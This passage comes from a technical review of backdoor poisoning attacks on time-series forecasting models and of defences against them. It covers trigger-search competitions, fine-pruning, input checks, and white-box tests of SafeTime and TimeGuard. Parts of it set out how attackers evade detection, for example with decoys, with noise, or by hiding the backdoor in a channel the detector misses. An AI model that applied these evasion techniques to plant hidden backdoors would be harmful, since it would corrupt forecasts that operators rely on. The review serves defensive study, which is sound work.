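Nguyen and colleagues measured how this share affects the results on PEMS03. When they raised the pool of trusted windows from 50% to 70%, the clean error fell from 18.06 to 17.85 and the attack error stayed at about 39. At 80%, the clean error was 17.81 but the attack error fell to 35.1, which suggests that poison was getting back in. A pool of 70% would have been the better choice here, but a defender who can't measure the attack error would not know to stop there.

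SafeTime's effect on clean error is less predictable. When DEBA-MTS poisoned the weather data, SafeTime flagged all six attacked channels and nine others, and the clean error tripled from 10.12 to 30.34. This left only six of the 21 channels from which to estimate the other 15. On the same dataset, a version of BackTime with a third as many events led to three false flags and an 83% increase in clean error.

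Acting on correct flags can also make a model less accurate. Under IFBA, SafeTime raised one model's clean error by between 4.7% and 31.6% on four of the five datasets. SafeTime flagged exactly the 51 attacked channels in PEMS08, yet this was one of the datasets where models often lost more than 5%. The estimated targets must have been worse training data than the originals, most of which were probably genuine.

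### Why published detection scores are a poor guide

A defender might choose a detector by its scores on standard anomaly benchmarks, but many of these scores are too high. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that most of the individual series in several popular collections have at least one of four flaws:

- The anomalies are so obvious that a trivial method finds them.
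- Anomalies are unrealistically common, which raises precision.
- Some of the labels are wrong.
- Anomalies tend to come at the end of a recording, often because the machine failed then, so a detector can do well by flagging the end.

*Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists six widely used datasets with such problems. Deng and Hooi tested GDN on one of them, SWaT, which was recorded at a water treatment plant.

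Point adjustment inflates scores further by counting a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags a single step in it. In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. A defender cleaning training data has to find every altered step, so the usual justification, that one alert is enough for an operator to react, doesn't apply.

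A detector that flags 5% of steps at random has a 43% chance of flagging at least one step in any given 11-step BackTime event. Point adjustment then counts every step in that event as detected, which raises the detector's F1 score from 0.09 to 0.56 if a third of all steps are altered. For a 52-step target pattern like BadTime's, the chance of flagging at least one step would be 93%.

*Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) reports that almost all recent deep-learning detectors are evaluated with point adjustment, often without clear disclosure, and that small networks and linear methods outperformed many of them.

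Newer measures are harder to inflate, but *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) shows that some scores can still be raised by making many attempts and keeping the best. Lyu gave random scores to 250 series and checked how often they reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. Measured by AUC, one random attempt succeeded on 4% of the series, and the best of 41 attempts succeeded on 60%. With the area under the precision-recall curve, the success rate rose only from 2% to 8%, because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalies in the data.

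Chance would matter less in a series with hundreds of poisoning events than in Lyu's series, which have just one anomaly each. But a researcher who tries many detector settings and reports only the best result makes the same mistake. Lyu recommends reporting a single run, or at least the number of attempts.

### Whether removing outliers improves forecasts

Replacing faulty data generally helps. Turowski and colleagues inserted artificial anomalies into four years of one customer's electricity readings and used eight forecasting methods to compare three strategies: leaving the anomalies in, giving the forecasting method the locations of the anomalies a detector had found, and replacing the detected readings with estimates.

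Replacing flagged values usually gave the most accurate forecasts, especially for unusual consumption, which made up 11% of the data. For meter faults, which made up 5%, linear regression did best on the untouched series, while a simple neural network and two methods that copy earlier values did best with the detector's information. No strategy was as accurate as training the forecaster on data without the anomalies.

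These results probably overstate how well replacing flagged values would work on real data. Turowski and colleagues chose detectors that had already performed well on the same data, and they compared the forecasts with the series as it was before they inserted the anomalies, so predicting unusual consumption did not improve a forecast's score. In a real record, a sudden rise in demand may have actually happened, and the grid operator would want a forecast of it.

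The benefit also depends on the forecaster. *Pastprop-RNN* (2021) tested corrected sales series on three kinds of model. The corrections helped recurrent neural networks, made almost no difference to exponential smoothing and made ARIMA, a classical statistical model, 0.2% to 0.5% worse. The recurrent networks had an advantage because they started from the same weights as the networks that had made the corrections.

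A defender can make training less sensitive to outliers instead of changing the data. In *Monte Carlo EM for Deep Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2021), adding spikes to about 0.4% of an electricity series raised the forecasting error from 0.155 to 0.209. A training method that allows for unlabelled anomalies kept the error to 0.170 and barely affected accuracy on the original data.

A simpler option is to train on the absolute error instead of the squared error. Suppose the true value is 100 but 30% of the records show 150. Minimizing the squared error gives the mean, 115, while minimizing the absolute error gives the median, 100. Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove in *RobustTSF* that the absolute error is robust to certain random anomalies if they affect less than half of the targets.

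Backdoors break that condition even when few targets in the whole series are false, because nearly all the targets that follow a complete trigger are false. The median after a trigger is therefore the attacker's value. Obioma and colleagues trained models to minimize absolute error and still found an implanted effect of 0.944 on one dataset.

Cheng and colleagues found that the position of an anomaly matters. When 20% of the readings were anomalous, the error on electricity data rose from 0.182 to 0.219 if the anomalies were at the end of the history, but did not rise if they were at the start. So a defender can probably keep windows whose only suspicious readings come early. In their review of earlier work, Cheng and colleagues warn that the classic method of detecting outliers, replacing them and retraining is very sensitive to the threshold.

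### Four ways to treat flagged data

The table compares the main options for an example with one year of data from one sensor, a 5% false positive rate, and 12-step histories and targets.

| Response | Clean data lost | Poison left | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | little, if reviewers judge well | everything the detector or reviewer misses | about 89 hours at one minute per flag |
| Dropping windows | about 71% of windows | missed events | low |
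| Masking in the loss | 5% of target values | missed targets, and triggers in histories | low, but requires changing the training code |
| Relabelling channels | all original targets in wrongly flagged channels | missed channels, and triggers in histories | low, but requires related channels |

Reviewing single time steps by hand is impractical. With the weaker detector in the first example, a reviewer would have to check 5,350 flags to find 252 altered steps, and might not recognise them. Reviewing whole channels is more realistic, because a reviewer can compare the readings from a few flagged sensors with maintenance logs, holidays and weather reports, or with the original records if they still exist.

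Dropping windows wastes the most data because each falsely flagged step removes 24 windows. If false flags were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, only 0.95^24, or 29%, of the windows would remain. False flags tend to cluster, so the real loss would be smaller, but every additional channel increases it. With 358 channels and a false positive rate of 0.1%, almost no window would be free of flags.

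The three whole-window filters that Nguyen and colleagues tested avoid this problem, but they barely weakened BackTime and raised the clean error on PEMS03 by 5% to 6%. Dropping windows makes sense mainly for short periods when the whole recording system failed.

Masking only the flagged targets keeps the rest of each window, so a false flag does little damage. This is the safest response when the defender doubts the flags, but any poisoned targets the detector misses stay in the training data. The detector can miss nearly all of them, as the outlier mask did. Masking a whole channel would remove the missed targets too, but the model would not learn to forecast that channel.

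Relabelling avoids both problems by replacing all of a flagged channel's targets, and it is the best choice when the unflagged channels predict the flagged one well. On traffic data, a few false flags did not measurably increase the average error, so a defender can use a fairly low threshold. On a small weather dataset, the same threshold could ruin the model. Obioma and colleagues suggest that relabelling only the suspicious stretches might do less harm, but any poisoned targets outside those stretches would remain.

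### Choosing a threshold without clean data

A defender without clean data can't measure the false positive rate but can estimate it from the suspect series. The following procedure combines parts of the published methods with standard statistics, and no one seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Decide what to flag and how many false flags are acceptable. For 358 sensors, the limit might be three channels. Setting it first prevents the defender from choosing whichever threshold gives the most convenient result.
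2. Turn missing-value codes into gaps, correct known faults and mark holidays and major storms.
3. Pick out suspicious moments, for example with robust z-scores, and score every channel by how closely its readings at those moments repeat. Then score every channel at the same moments moved by random whole numbers of days. Repeat this second scoring 200 times and write down the highest score of any channel each time. Use the tenth-highest of these 200 scores as the threshold. If the moved moments are typical of clean data, the chance of any false flag is about 5%, without assuming a normal distribution.
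4. Repeat the test with different settings and keep the channels that are flagged nearly every time. When Obioma and colleagues varied SafeTime's settings one at a time, it always found between 2,754 and 2,763 of 2,765 attacked channels, but false flags on the clean series ranged from 10 to 54.
5. Add a harmless repeated pattern to a few channels in a copy of the series and check whether the detector finds it. If it doesn't, the absence of flags means little.
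6. Train the model with and without the chosen response and compare the errors on recent data, for example with the 5% error limit that Obioma and colleagues set for their outlier mask.

Poison can distort steps 3 and 6. Events on the comparison days raise the threshold, and target patterns in the recent data make a model that still has the backdoor look more accurate. The error limit can therefore rule out a good defence, but it would probably have caught the case in which the error tripled.

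The last step should use the model the owner plans to deploy, because the same false flags on weather data improved TimesNet by 13% and worsened Informer by 37%. If relabelling exceeds the limit, the defender can mask the flagged targets instead and repeat the comparison.

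## Checking the model after training

If a screen misses poisoned data, or the model's owner never sees the training data, the defender can still examine the trained model. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* that performance figures, such as error on ordinary inputs, are very unlikely to reveal a poisoned model.

The defender can instead search for the trigger, try to remove the backdoor by retraining or pruning the model, or check each live input for a trigger. Most of these methods need clean data, which a defender with a suspect series may not have.

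### The Trojan Horse Hunt

From May to August 2025, the European Space Agency ran a public competition to find triggers hidden in forecasting models. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 217 teams submitted solutions.

The competition simulated a security check on an updated model. Operators regularly retrain models that forecast spacecraft telemetry (the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground), and an attacker could poison the new data each time. The auditor may not have that data, for example because a contractor trained the model.

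The organisers trained a neural network called N-HiTS on 14 years of readings from three channels of a real mission. They then made 45 copies and trained each a little further, 44 of them on data with a trigger and one on clean data as a control. Each trigger was 75 time steps long, or 12.5 hours, and affected one or more channels. The organisers added it to the readings every 400 steps, so the model learned to forecast a repeat of the pattern whenever it appeared in the history. If f is the poisoned model, X an ordinary history and T the trigger, then

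f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T.

The teams received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 copies. They also knew how long the triggers were and that the forecasts would repeat them, but not the triggers' shapes or the delay before the repeat.

The score was the average error of the reconstructed trigger as a share of the true trigger's range. For a true value y and a reconstructed value ŷ, the error is

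min(|y − ŷ| / R, 1),

where R is the distance between the trigger's highest and lowest values, counting zero as one of the values. Suppose the trigger is 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and a team submits 0, 0.04, 0.05, 0.01. R is 0.05, so the errors are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the score is 0.1. The real scores averaged 225 values per trigger, and 30 of the 45 models counted towards the final ranking.

| Submission | Score (lower is better) |
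|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' baseline method | 0.150 |
| Popular public solution | 0.098 |
| Third place | 0.057 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

A submission of all zeros scored fairly well because many triggers left one or two of the three channels unchanged. The organisers' baseline, adapted from the image defence Neural Cleanse, was only 13% better than all zeros. Half of the teams did no better than all zeros, and only 14 teams improved on the public solution.

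### How the winner found the triggers

The winner, Ambros Marzetta, used the fact that the forecast repeats the trigger. For a candidate trigger δ, let r = f(X + δ) − f(X) be the change it causes in the forecast. His method looks for candidates with a high value of

‖r‖ / (‖r − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001).

The top of the fraction is large if the candidate changes the forecast a lot, and the bottom is small if the change is a copy of the candidate. An all-zero candidate scores zero because it changes nothing. The search has five steps:

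1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as steps, lines and square waves, in different channels and at five positions in the history.
2. Adjust the best one by stretching, shifting, tilting or smoothing it.
3. Refine it with gradient descent, testing it at many random places in the clean data.
4. Replace the candidate with the change r that it causes, and repeat.
5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are tiny.

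The fourth step works because the model reproduces the true trigger when given it as input. If the true trigger peaks at 0.05 and the candidate at 0.03, the model's output might peak at 0.045, making it a better candidate. But this only works if the candidate is already fairly close to the true trigger.

The winning solution took about 13 hours for the 45 models, or 17 minutes each, and the second-place solution took about an hour in total. A day of computing is acceptable for checking a spacecraft model, but these models had only three channels, and models with more channels may take longer.

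### What stayed hard

The best score on the hardest trigger, a square wave in two channels, was 0.043. The second-place team's method smoothed it until it resembled a sine wave, and the third-place team found the shape but made it much too small. Smoothing also spoiled the second-place team's reconstruction of a rapid random oscillation, which two other leading teams recovered almost exactly. Some triggers were hard to position because the model also reacted to slightly shifted copies of them.

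The third-place team failed to reconstruct one trigger, and the popular public solution missed four, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is clean. The competition included only one unpoisoned control, which is far too few to estimate a false positive rate. The leading teams correctly submitted zeros for it, but the second-place team did so by hand after its search kept failing to settle.

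BackTime's triggers would be much harder to find. Its target pattern has a different shape from its trigger, so a search cannot look for a forecast that copies the candidate trigger. It would have to look for any unusually strong response, but forecasting models respond to most changes in recent history. BackTime's triggers also vary between events and span about a hundred channels in PEMS03. TDBA's delays would complicate the search further, since Obioma and colleagues describe them as drawn separately for every event and channel. Kotowski and colleagues suggest BackTime, BadTime and varying delays for future competitions. They had expected some leading teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, but the known solutions all worked from the forecasts.

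Searching for a trigger is most useful when an auditor has a trusted earlier version of the model and wants to know what an update changed. Kotowski and colleagues point out that a reconstructed trigger may be harmless, since an engineer could recognise it as a legitimate new sequence of commands followed by the spacecraft's normal response.

### Repairing the model with clean data

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean data to gradually weaken the backdoor. Pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs, because those parts might contain the backdoor. Fine-pruning combines the two methods.

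Xiang and colleagues tested these methods on BadTime, whose attacker controls the training platform. The victim gets back a poisoned model but still has the original clean data. The tests used the forecasting model TimesNet and measured success by the removal rate,

(E_defended − E_backdoored) / (E_clean − E_backdoored),

where E is the distance between the model's forecast and the attacker's target. On the transformer dataset ETTh1, this distance was 0.781 for a model trained on clean data and 0.336 for the backdoored one. A defence that raised it to 0.6 would have removed 0.264/0.445, or 59%, of the backdoor.

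The table gives the removal rates of fine-tuning and fine-pruning for four amounts of clean data, as shares of the training set.

| Clean data | ETTh1: fine-tuning | ETTh1: fine-pruning | ETTm1: fine-tuning | ETTm1: fine-pruning | Weather: fine-tuning | Weather: fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% | 53.5% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 28.9% | 69.4% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
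| 20% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 57.1% | 81.0% | 65.5% | 47.9% |
| 50% | 88.8% | 96.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% | 94.5% | 62.0% |

Pruning 90% of the channels in one layer of the network by itself removed only about 34% of the backdoor on ETTh1, 28% to 29% on ETTm1 and 12% to 13% on weather data, and more clean data did not help. Xiang and colleagues explain that BadTime builds its trigger from real stretches of data, so the trigger activates the same parts of the network as ordinary inputs do.

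Half of the training data was enough to remove most of the backdoor, but a defender with that much clean data could train a new model on it instead. With 5%, every method left at least 32% of the backdoor in place. Fine-pruning worked best on the two transformer datasets but was clearly worse than fine-tuning on weather data once the defender had 20% or more. The defender can't tell which method worked better, because calculating the removal rate requires the trigger and the target. Clean error doesn't help either, because it stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's error in every test, whether the method had removed 12% of the backdoor or 98%.

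Nguyen and colleagues tested repair methods against BackTime, using 5% of the training windows as clean data. They included two more methods, neural attention distillation (NAD) and IMS. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. IMS searches for small input changes that act like a trigger and learns which parts of the network to suppress. The table shows the attack error averaged over three forecasting models, where higher is better for the defender.

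| Method | PEMS03 | Weather | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.2 | 51.1 | 1.29 |
| Fine-pruning | 19.7 | 48.3 | 1.29 |
| NAD | 18.2 | 43.7 | 1.21 |
| IMS | 14.4 | 15.9 | 1.01 |

On PEMS03, none of these methods came close to the 39.3 that TimeGuard achieved during training. Results were better on weather data but depended heavily on the model. Fine-tuning raised the attack error from 8.0 to 69.5 for FEDformer but only from 15.3 to 17.0 for SimpleTM. IMS had almost no effect on two of the three datasets. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because IMS searches all channels at once, which blurs a trigger that occupies only some of them.

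Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD also raised the clean error by about 6% to 12%. That increase might be acceptable if the owner strongly suspects that the model is poisoned, but not if the treatment is a routine precaution.

These methods suit an owner who sent clean data to an untrustworthy trainer. If the owner's series is poisoned, fine-tuning on part of it could teach the model the backdoor again. Fine-tuning on newer readings would be better if the attacker had no access to them.

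### Unlearning the trigger

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing a trained model, and screening the original training data won't find it. In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) used unrelated data to plant such backdoors in time-series classifiers, then tested a defence.

The defence ranks samples by how strongly the last layers of the network respond to them and treats the top 5% as poisoned. It then trains the model for 20 epochs to minimise

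(loss on the remaining samples) − α × (loss on the suspected samples),

where α falls from 10 to 1. This resembles the second stage of anti-backdoor learning (ABL), but the selection uses the network's activity instead of a low loss.

The averages below cover two networks and three kinds of trigger.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
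| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 74.9% | 15.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| TwoPatterns (simulated signals) | 48.6% | 2.5% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
| Coffee (spectra of coffee beans) | 76.9% | 29.5% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| BirdChicken (outlines of images) | 93.3% | 53.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% |

The defence worked well on the first two datasets. On TwoPatterns, it restored some of the accuracy lost to the attack. On Coffee, which has two classes, it left the classifier hardly better than guessing. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to training sets of only about 20 samples, and 5% of 20 is a single sample. Attack success rose in two of the 24 individual tests, in one of them from 60% to 90%.

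The defence also needs data that contains the trigger. In these experiments, 10% of the samples were poisoned, but someone who receives only a tampered model may have no triggered samples to unlearn.

Nobody seems to have tested this defence on forecasting models. It gives each sample a single score, so dilution across channels would probably weaken it too.

### Checking live inputs

Another option is to leave the model as it is and look for triggers in the inputs it receives. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three such methods from image classification:

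- STRIP mixes the input with many random clean samples. A strong trigger keeps forcing the attacker's class, so the predictions vary unusually little. The defender needs a pool of clean samples.
- TeCo damages the input in several ways, such as adding noise or smoothing it, and increases the damage step by step. A triggered image may keep its class under one kind of damage but lose it quickly under another, while a clean image reacts more evenly. This method needs no clean data.
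- IBD-PSC amplifies the later layers of the network. Triggered images tend to keep their class as the amplification increases, while clean ones change. The defender needs access to the inside of the model and some clean data.

All three rely on whether the predicted class changes. If a classifier labels all 100 mixed copies of a picture "cat", that consistency is suspicious. A forecaster outputs no class, and nearly every change to the input moves its forecast a little. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured how far the forecasts moved, but a triggered forecast might vary between 140 and 150 and a clean one between 95 and 105, which is the same spread at a different level. In an attack on 30% of the channels, the other 70% also dilute any difference in spread.

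The table shows the AUCs, averaged over three forecasting models, for a fixed random trigger and for BackTime.

| Method | PEMS03: random | PEMS03: BackTime | Weather: random | Weather: BackTime | ETTm1: random | ETTm1: BackTime | Seconds for 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.477 | 198–278 |
| TeCo | 0.563 | 0.478 | 0.581 | 0.547 | 0.614 | 0.524 | 25–38 |
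| IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.486 | 0.317 | 0.390 | 0.378 | 0.486 | about 10 |

TeCo was the best, with an average AUC of 0.551, which is close to guessing. Some of the other AUCs are well below 0.5, so the detector would work better in reverse. STRIP's 0.300 on weather data would become 0.700 if the defender flagged the inputs with the most variation instead of the least. But STRIP's AUC on the same dataset was 0.589 for the frequency-based attack FreqBack, where reversing it would make detection worse, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which direction to use.

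Nguyen and colleagues also consider these methods too slow for real-time use. Making 200 forecasts took about 2 seconds without any check. With STRIP, it took more than 200 seconds on two of the datasets and just under 200 seconds on the third. That delay would matter for a system that responds within milliseconds, but even the slowest result averaged 1.4 seconds per forecast, which is fast enough for a traffic sensor that reports every five minutes.

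Accuracy is the bigger problem. A model that forecasts every five minutes makes 8,640 forecasts in 30 days. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector would raise about 432 false alarms in that time. With an AUC of 0.55, it would probably also miss most of the real triggers.

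## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Most of the results so far come from attacks that researchers designed before the defence existed. Those attackers were not trying to evade it, so a good score against them is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows how it works. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, point out that most defences are based on insights into how particular attacks work, and that attackers can often evade them with little effort. For example, the frequency detector for images often missed a smooth trigger that its own designers built.

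An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs poisoned samples to evade it. This assumption is realistic for forecasting data because the TimeGuard and SafeTime papers describe their methods in detail, and TimeGuard's code is public.

### An evaluation protocol

The following procedure is based mainly on how Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime:

1. State what the attacker knows and can change. In the hardest case, the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and the exact series the defender will receive, and can run the defence on every candidate poison.
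2. Fix the search budget in advance, including the number of candidates and the feedback the attacker gets on each one.
3. Train a model on each final poison without the defence and measure the implanted effect, to confirm that there is a backdoor to remove.
4. Apply the defence and train the model again from scratch. Repeat this with several model designs.
5. Report the implanted effect before and after, along with the clean error and the response of a model trained on clean data. Give the worst case as well as the average.

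The budget matters because a failed search shows only that the attack did not succeed within that budget. If 70 independent attempts all fail, each attempt could still have about a 4% chance of success (at the 95% confidence level), and a real attacker can make thousands. The 4% figure is only a rough guide, because attempts that build on earlier ones are not independent.

Detection rates can mislead if nobody checks that the poison works. In one test on PEMS03, the attacker poisoned each channel at different random times, and SafeTime found only 51 of the 107 attacked channels. This is weak evidence of a serious failure, because the attack hardly created a backdoor. The implanted effect was just 0.045 without any defence.

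The choice of model and dataset can also determine the result. One PEMS03 poison had an implanted effect of 0.064 on the forecasting model FEDformer and 0.577 on iTransformer, so anyone testing only on FEDformer would have dismissed it. In another experiment, the attacker timed the events for moments when the attacked channels were already moving together. This raised the effect from 0.113 to 0.586 on PEMS03 but reduced it from 0.890 to 0.011 on electricity data.

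### TimeGuard's adaptive test

TimeGuard first looks for windows that a model can reconstruct in reverse and that differ from their nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on PEMS03 against a version of BackTime that targeted both criteria by making the history before a target pattern easier to reconstruct and the poisoned windows less similar to each other.

The table shows the attack error, which defenders want to be high, and FDER, the defence score on which 0.5 means no benefit.

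| Model | No defence: BackTime | No defence: adaptive | TimeGuard: BackTime | TimeGuard: adaptive | FDER: BackTime | FDER: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 10.8 | 13.8 | 41.2 | 30.0 | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| SimpleTM | 9.1 | 10.7 | 36.6 | 22.4 | 0.875 | 0.754 |
| TimesNet | 22.7 | 21.5 | 40.1 | 39.3 | 0.701 | 0.726 |
| Average | 14.2 | 15.3 | 39.3 | 30.6 | 0.808 | 0.744 |

The attack became slightly weaker, since its average error without a defence rose from 14.2 to 15.3. The poisoned models' clean error also rose, from 17.6 to 18.8, mostly because of TimesNet.

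The 0.064 drop in FDER understates how much protection TimeGuard lost. TimeGuard raised the attack error by 25.1 against BackTime but by 15.2 against the adaptive attack, a 39% smaller increase. For SimpleTM, the increase was 58% smaller. The rule for admitting new windows during training provided most of the remaining protection. Without the rule's distance criterion, FDER against the adaptive attack was 0.543.

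This test was not very demanding, because the attacker tried nine combinations of settings on one dataset, and the description does not mention running TimeGuard on the candidate poisons. TimeGuard had more trouble with an ordinary BackTime attack that used a different, up-and-down target pattern. FDER was 0.709 in that test, although the attack was also weaker to begin with.

Obioma and colleagues later gave TimeGuard a harder test by adding different natural noise to every copy of BackTime's trigger and target pattern, which makes the poisoned windows less alike. On PEMS03 with FEDformer, the attack success rate under TimeGuard was 0.139 at the lowest noise level and 0.873 at the highest. At the highest level, the rate was 0.923 without a defence, so TimeGuard barely helped, and 0.110 with SafeTime.

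The problem extended beyond one model. At a medium noise level, averaged over five datasets and six models, the success rate was 0.658 without a defence, 0.440 with TimeGuard and 0.144 with SafeTime. The noise weakened the attack on some datasets, as Nguyen and colleagues' theory predicts. The undefended success rate fell from 0.854 to 0.486 on the electricity data, but only from 0.787 to 0.768 on PEMS03.

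Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if the trigger and target pattern resemble common movements in the data, such as a nearly straight rise, a filter has to either remove many genuine windows or keep the poisoned ones.

### SafeTime's white-box test

SafeTime flags channels with suspiciously repetitive patterns and replaces their training targets with estimates from the other channels. In the white-box test, the attacker knew exactly how it does this, had the same series as the defender and could run SafeTime on it.

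The attacker started from BackTime poisons on five datasets, with 352 attacked channels in total, and rewrote only the target patterns. Fixed-goal poisons kept the original target pattern but added different natural variation to each copy. Outcome-goal poisons kept only the pattern's average rise and varied its shape. In some versions, the attacker checked which channels SafeTime flagged and rewrote their target patterns with more variation, for up to six rounds. The search covered 70 candidate poisons.

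SafeTime found 351 of the 352 channels. The table shows the implanted effects for these poisons and several variants.

| What the attacker varied | Attacked channels found | Effect without defence | Effect with SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal and outcome-goal poisons, five datasets | all but one | 0.606 to 0.946 | at most 0.015 |
| Shared direction but no average rise, PEMS03 and electricity | all but one | 0.870 to 0.945 | 0.007 to 0.042 |
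| Up or down depending on the recent trend, PEMS03 and electricity | all but one | 0.552 to 0.703 where it implanted | 0.010 to 0.049 |
| Different timing in each channel, PEMS03 | 51 to 88 of 107 | 0.039 to 0.048 | 0.037 to 0.044 |
| Only the channel that SafeTime had missed, electricity | 0 of 1 | 0.542 and 0.565 | 0.495 and 0.559 |

Obioma and colleagues report in their abstract that the fixed-goal and outcome-goal poisons had effects of 0.73 to 0.95 before the defence, but the effects were as low as 0.606 on PEMS04 and 0.695 on PEMS08.

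Feedback from SafeTime did not help the attacker. Outcome-goal poisons kept an effect of at most 0.009 with feedback and at most 0.015 without it. When the researchers retrained other models on the feedback-guided outcome-goal poisons for PEMS03 and electricity, the highest remaining effect was 0.039.

Obioma and colleagues separately tested an attacker who combined simpler changes, such as attacking fewer channels, using smaller or smoother triggers and hiding events among natural movements. They ran 30 combinations on three datasets. A smooth trigger in two of the 21 weather channels had a success rate of 0.986 without a defence, 0.483 with TimeGuard and 0.036 with SafeTime.

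This is much stronger evidence than a score against fixed attacks, but the search was limited because the attacker used SafeTime's flags as feedback and retrained forecasting models only for the final poisons. An attacker who retrained a model for each candidate could search for poison that survives relabelling even when SafeTime flags the channel. The same researchers designed the defence and the attacker, and no independent group seems to have published an adaptive attack on SafeTime.

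### What hiding costs the attacker

SafeTime holds up well in these tests because it looks for the same evidence that the model learns the backdoor from. Obioma and colleagues prove this for models that minimise squared error. After a trigger, such a model's forecast shifts by the average difference between the poisoned targets and the values that would naturally have followed.

Suppose an attacker poisons three samples with similar histories, raising their traffic targets by 8, 10 and 12 vehicles. The model learns the average rise, 10. If the attacker instead raises half of the targets by 10 and lowers the other half by 10, the model learns no change. The attacker can vary individual samples as much as they like, as long as the changes still average to the rise they want the model to learn.

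The experiments support this. When the poisoned targets on PEMS03 had varied shapes and a shared rise, the implanted effect was 0.748. When the researchers removed the shared rise, it fell to 0.025. When they also left triggers out of the training data, SafeTime found none of the 107 attacked channels, but the effect was only 0.085.

Spreading the events over different times in different channels makes them harder to find but also weakens the backdoor, as it did with the original BackTime poison. It reduced the effect of the shared-rise poison from 0.748 to 0.048.

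An attacker could try to exploit the averaging by making the change depend on the preceding traffic, for example by raising values when traffic was rising and lowering them when it was falling. The changes then average to about zero over the whole series, but not after any one traffic pattern, so a model can still learn them. SafeTime also found these poisons (third row of the table above), which suggests that it does not depend on a constant rise.

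However, the proof does not guarantee that a defender will find the shared part. SafeTime works only if that part repeats visibly within a channel or across channels, and if there are enough unaltered channels to estimate the flagged ones.

### Backdoors that survived

The most successful white-box attack used the one electricity channel that SafeTime never flagged. The attacker restored the other 95 channels to their original values and kept the backdoor in that channel. The backdoor's implanted effect fell only from 0.542 to 0.495 in the fixed-goal version and from 0.565 to 0.559 in the outcome-goal version.

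The attacker had to give up 95 of 96 channels, but that loss may not matter much. Each channel in this dataset records an electricity load, and the attack error in the remaining channel was about 97,000, compared with an average of roughly 1,000 for the full attack. This suggests that the channel records an unusually large load, which an attacker might especially want to control.

SafeTime usually finds single-channel attacks. In another experiment with three attacks on each of the five datasets, it flagged the poisoned channel all 15 times. But it missed an attack on a single PEMS03 channel that used few events and a small trigger. The attack success rate was 0.232 without a defence and 0.228 with SafeTime, compared with 0.097 when the trigger was absent. The trigger therefore raised the rate by 0.135 before the defence, but much of that increase may be a natural reaction to the trigger,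 since a model trained on clean data had a success rate of 0.191. TimeGuard reduced the rate to 0.164.

On PEMS04, SafeTime found 11 of 31 attacked channels when the attacker poisoned 10% of the channels, with events at 1% of time steps. The attack's success rate fell from 0.297 to 0.253. The attack was weak even before the defence, since about 20% of forecasts on PEMS04 land closer to the target without any trigger. Still, a defender who used the flags to identify tampered sensors would have missed about two-thirds of them.

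A much stronger backdoor survived when BackTime attacked half of the channels, the limit of SafeTime's assumptions. In almost every case, SafeTime found at least 98.8% of the attacked channels and left an effect of at most 0.093. But on the electricity data poisoned for PatchTST, it found only 1 of the 160 attacked channels and left an effect of 0.949. TimeGuard reduced that backdoor's effect to 0.007, but it left effects between 0.468 and 0.842 for four of the other five models on the same dataset.

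SafeTime can evidently fail completely once the attacked channels are no longer a clear minority. No published test covers an attacker who chooses new channels for every event. Such an attacker could leave no clean channels for estimating the others.

Correctly flagging poisoned data may not stop a model from reacting to the trigger. In tests with one poisoned PEMS03 channel, the average attack success rate against iTransformer was 0.68 without a defence and 0.54 with SafeTime. Obioma and colleagues attribute such results to iTransformer itself, which responds to these triggers even when trained only on clean data. Cleaning the training data therefore can't remove this response.

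### Decoys and tampering with the reconstruction

An attacker could try to make a defence flag too much by planting decoys, which are suspicious patterns in channels they don't want to attack. Obioma and colleagues planted decoys in 10% of the channels. SafeTime flagged all 216 decoy channels but also found 626 of the 627 channels that were actually under attack. The attack success rate was 0.071, compared with 0.069 without decoys.

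The decoys therefore produced false flags, but these raised the median clean error by only 1.6%. The error could still have risen much more in individual cases, and false flags on the small weather dataset have caused much more damage in other tests. An attacker who only wants to make the forecasts worse might find decoys useful.

The attacker can also tamper with the channels that SafeTime uses to estimate flagged ones. If those channels contain a faint copy of the target pattern, the estimates may reproduce it. Obioma and colleagues limited the size of this copy to a fraction or multiple of each channel's standard deviation.

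| Largest echo | Success without defence | Success with SafeTime | Success with TimeGuard | Median change in clean error with SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 0.962 | 0.106 | 0.276 | +0.4% |
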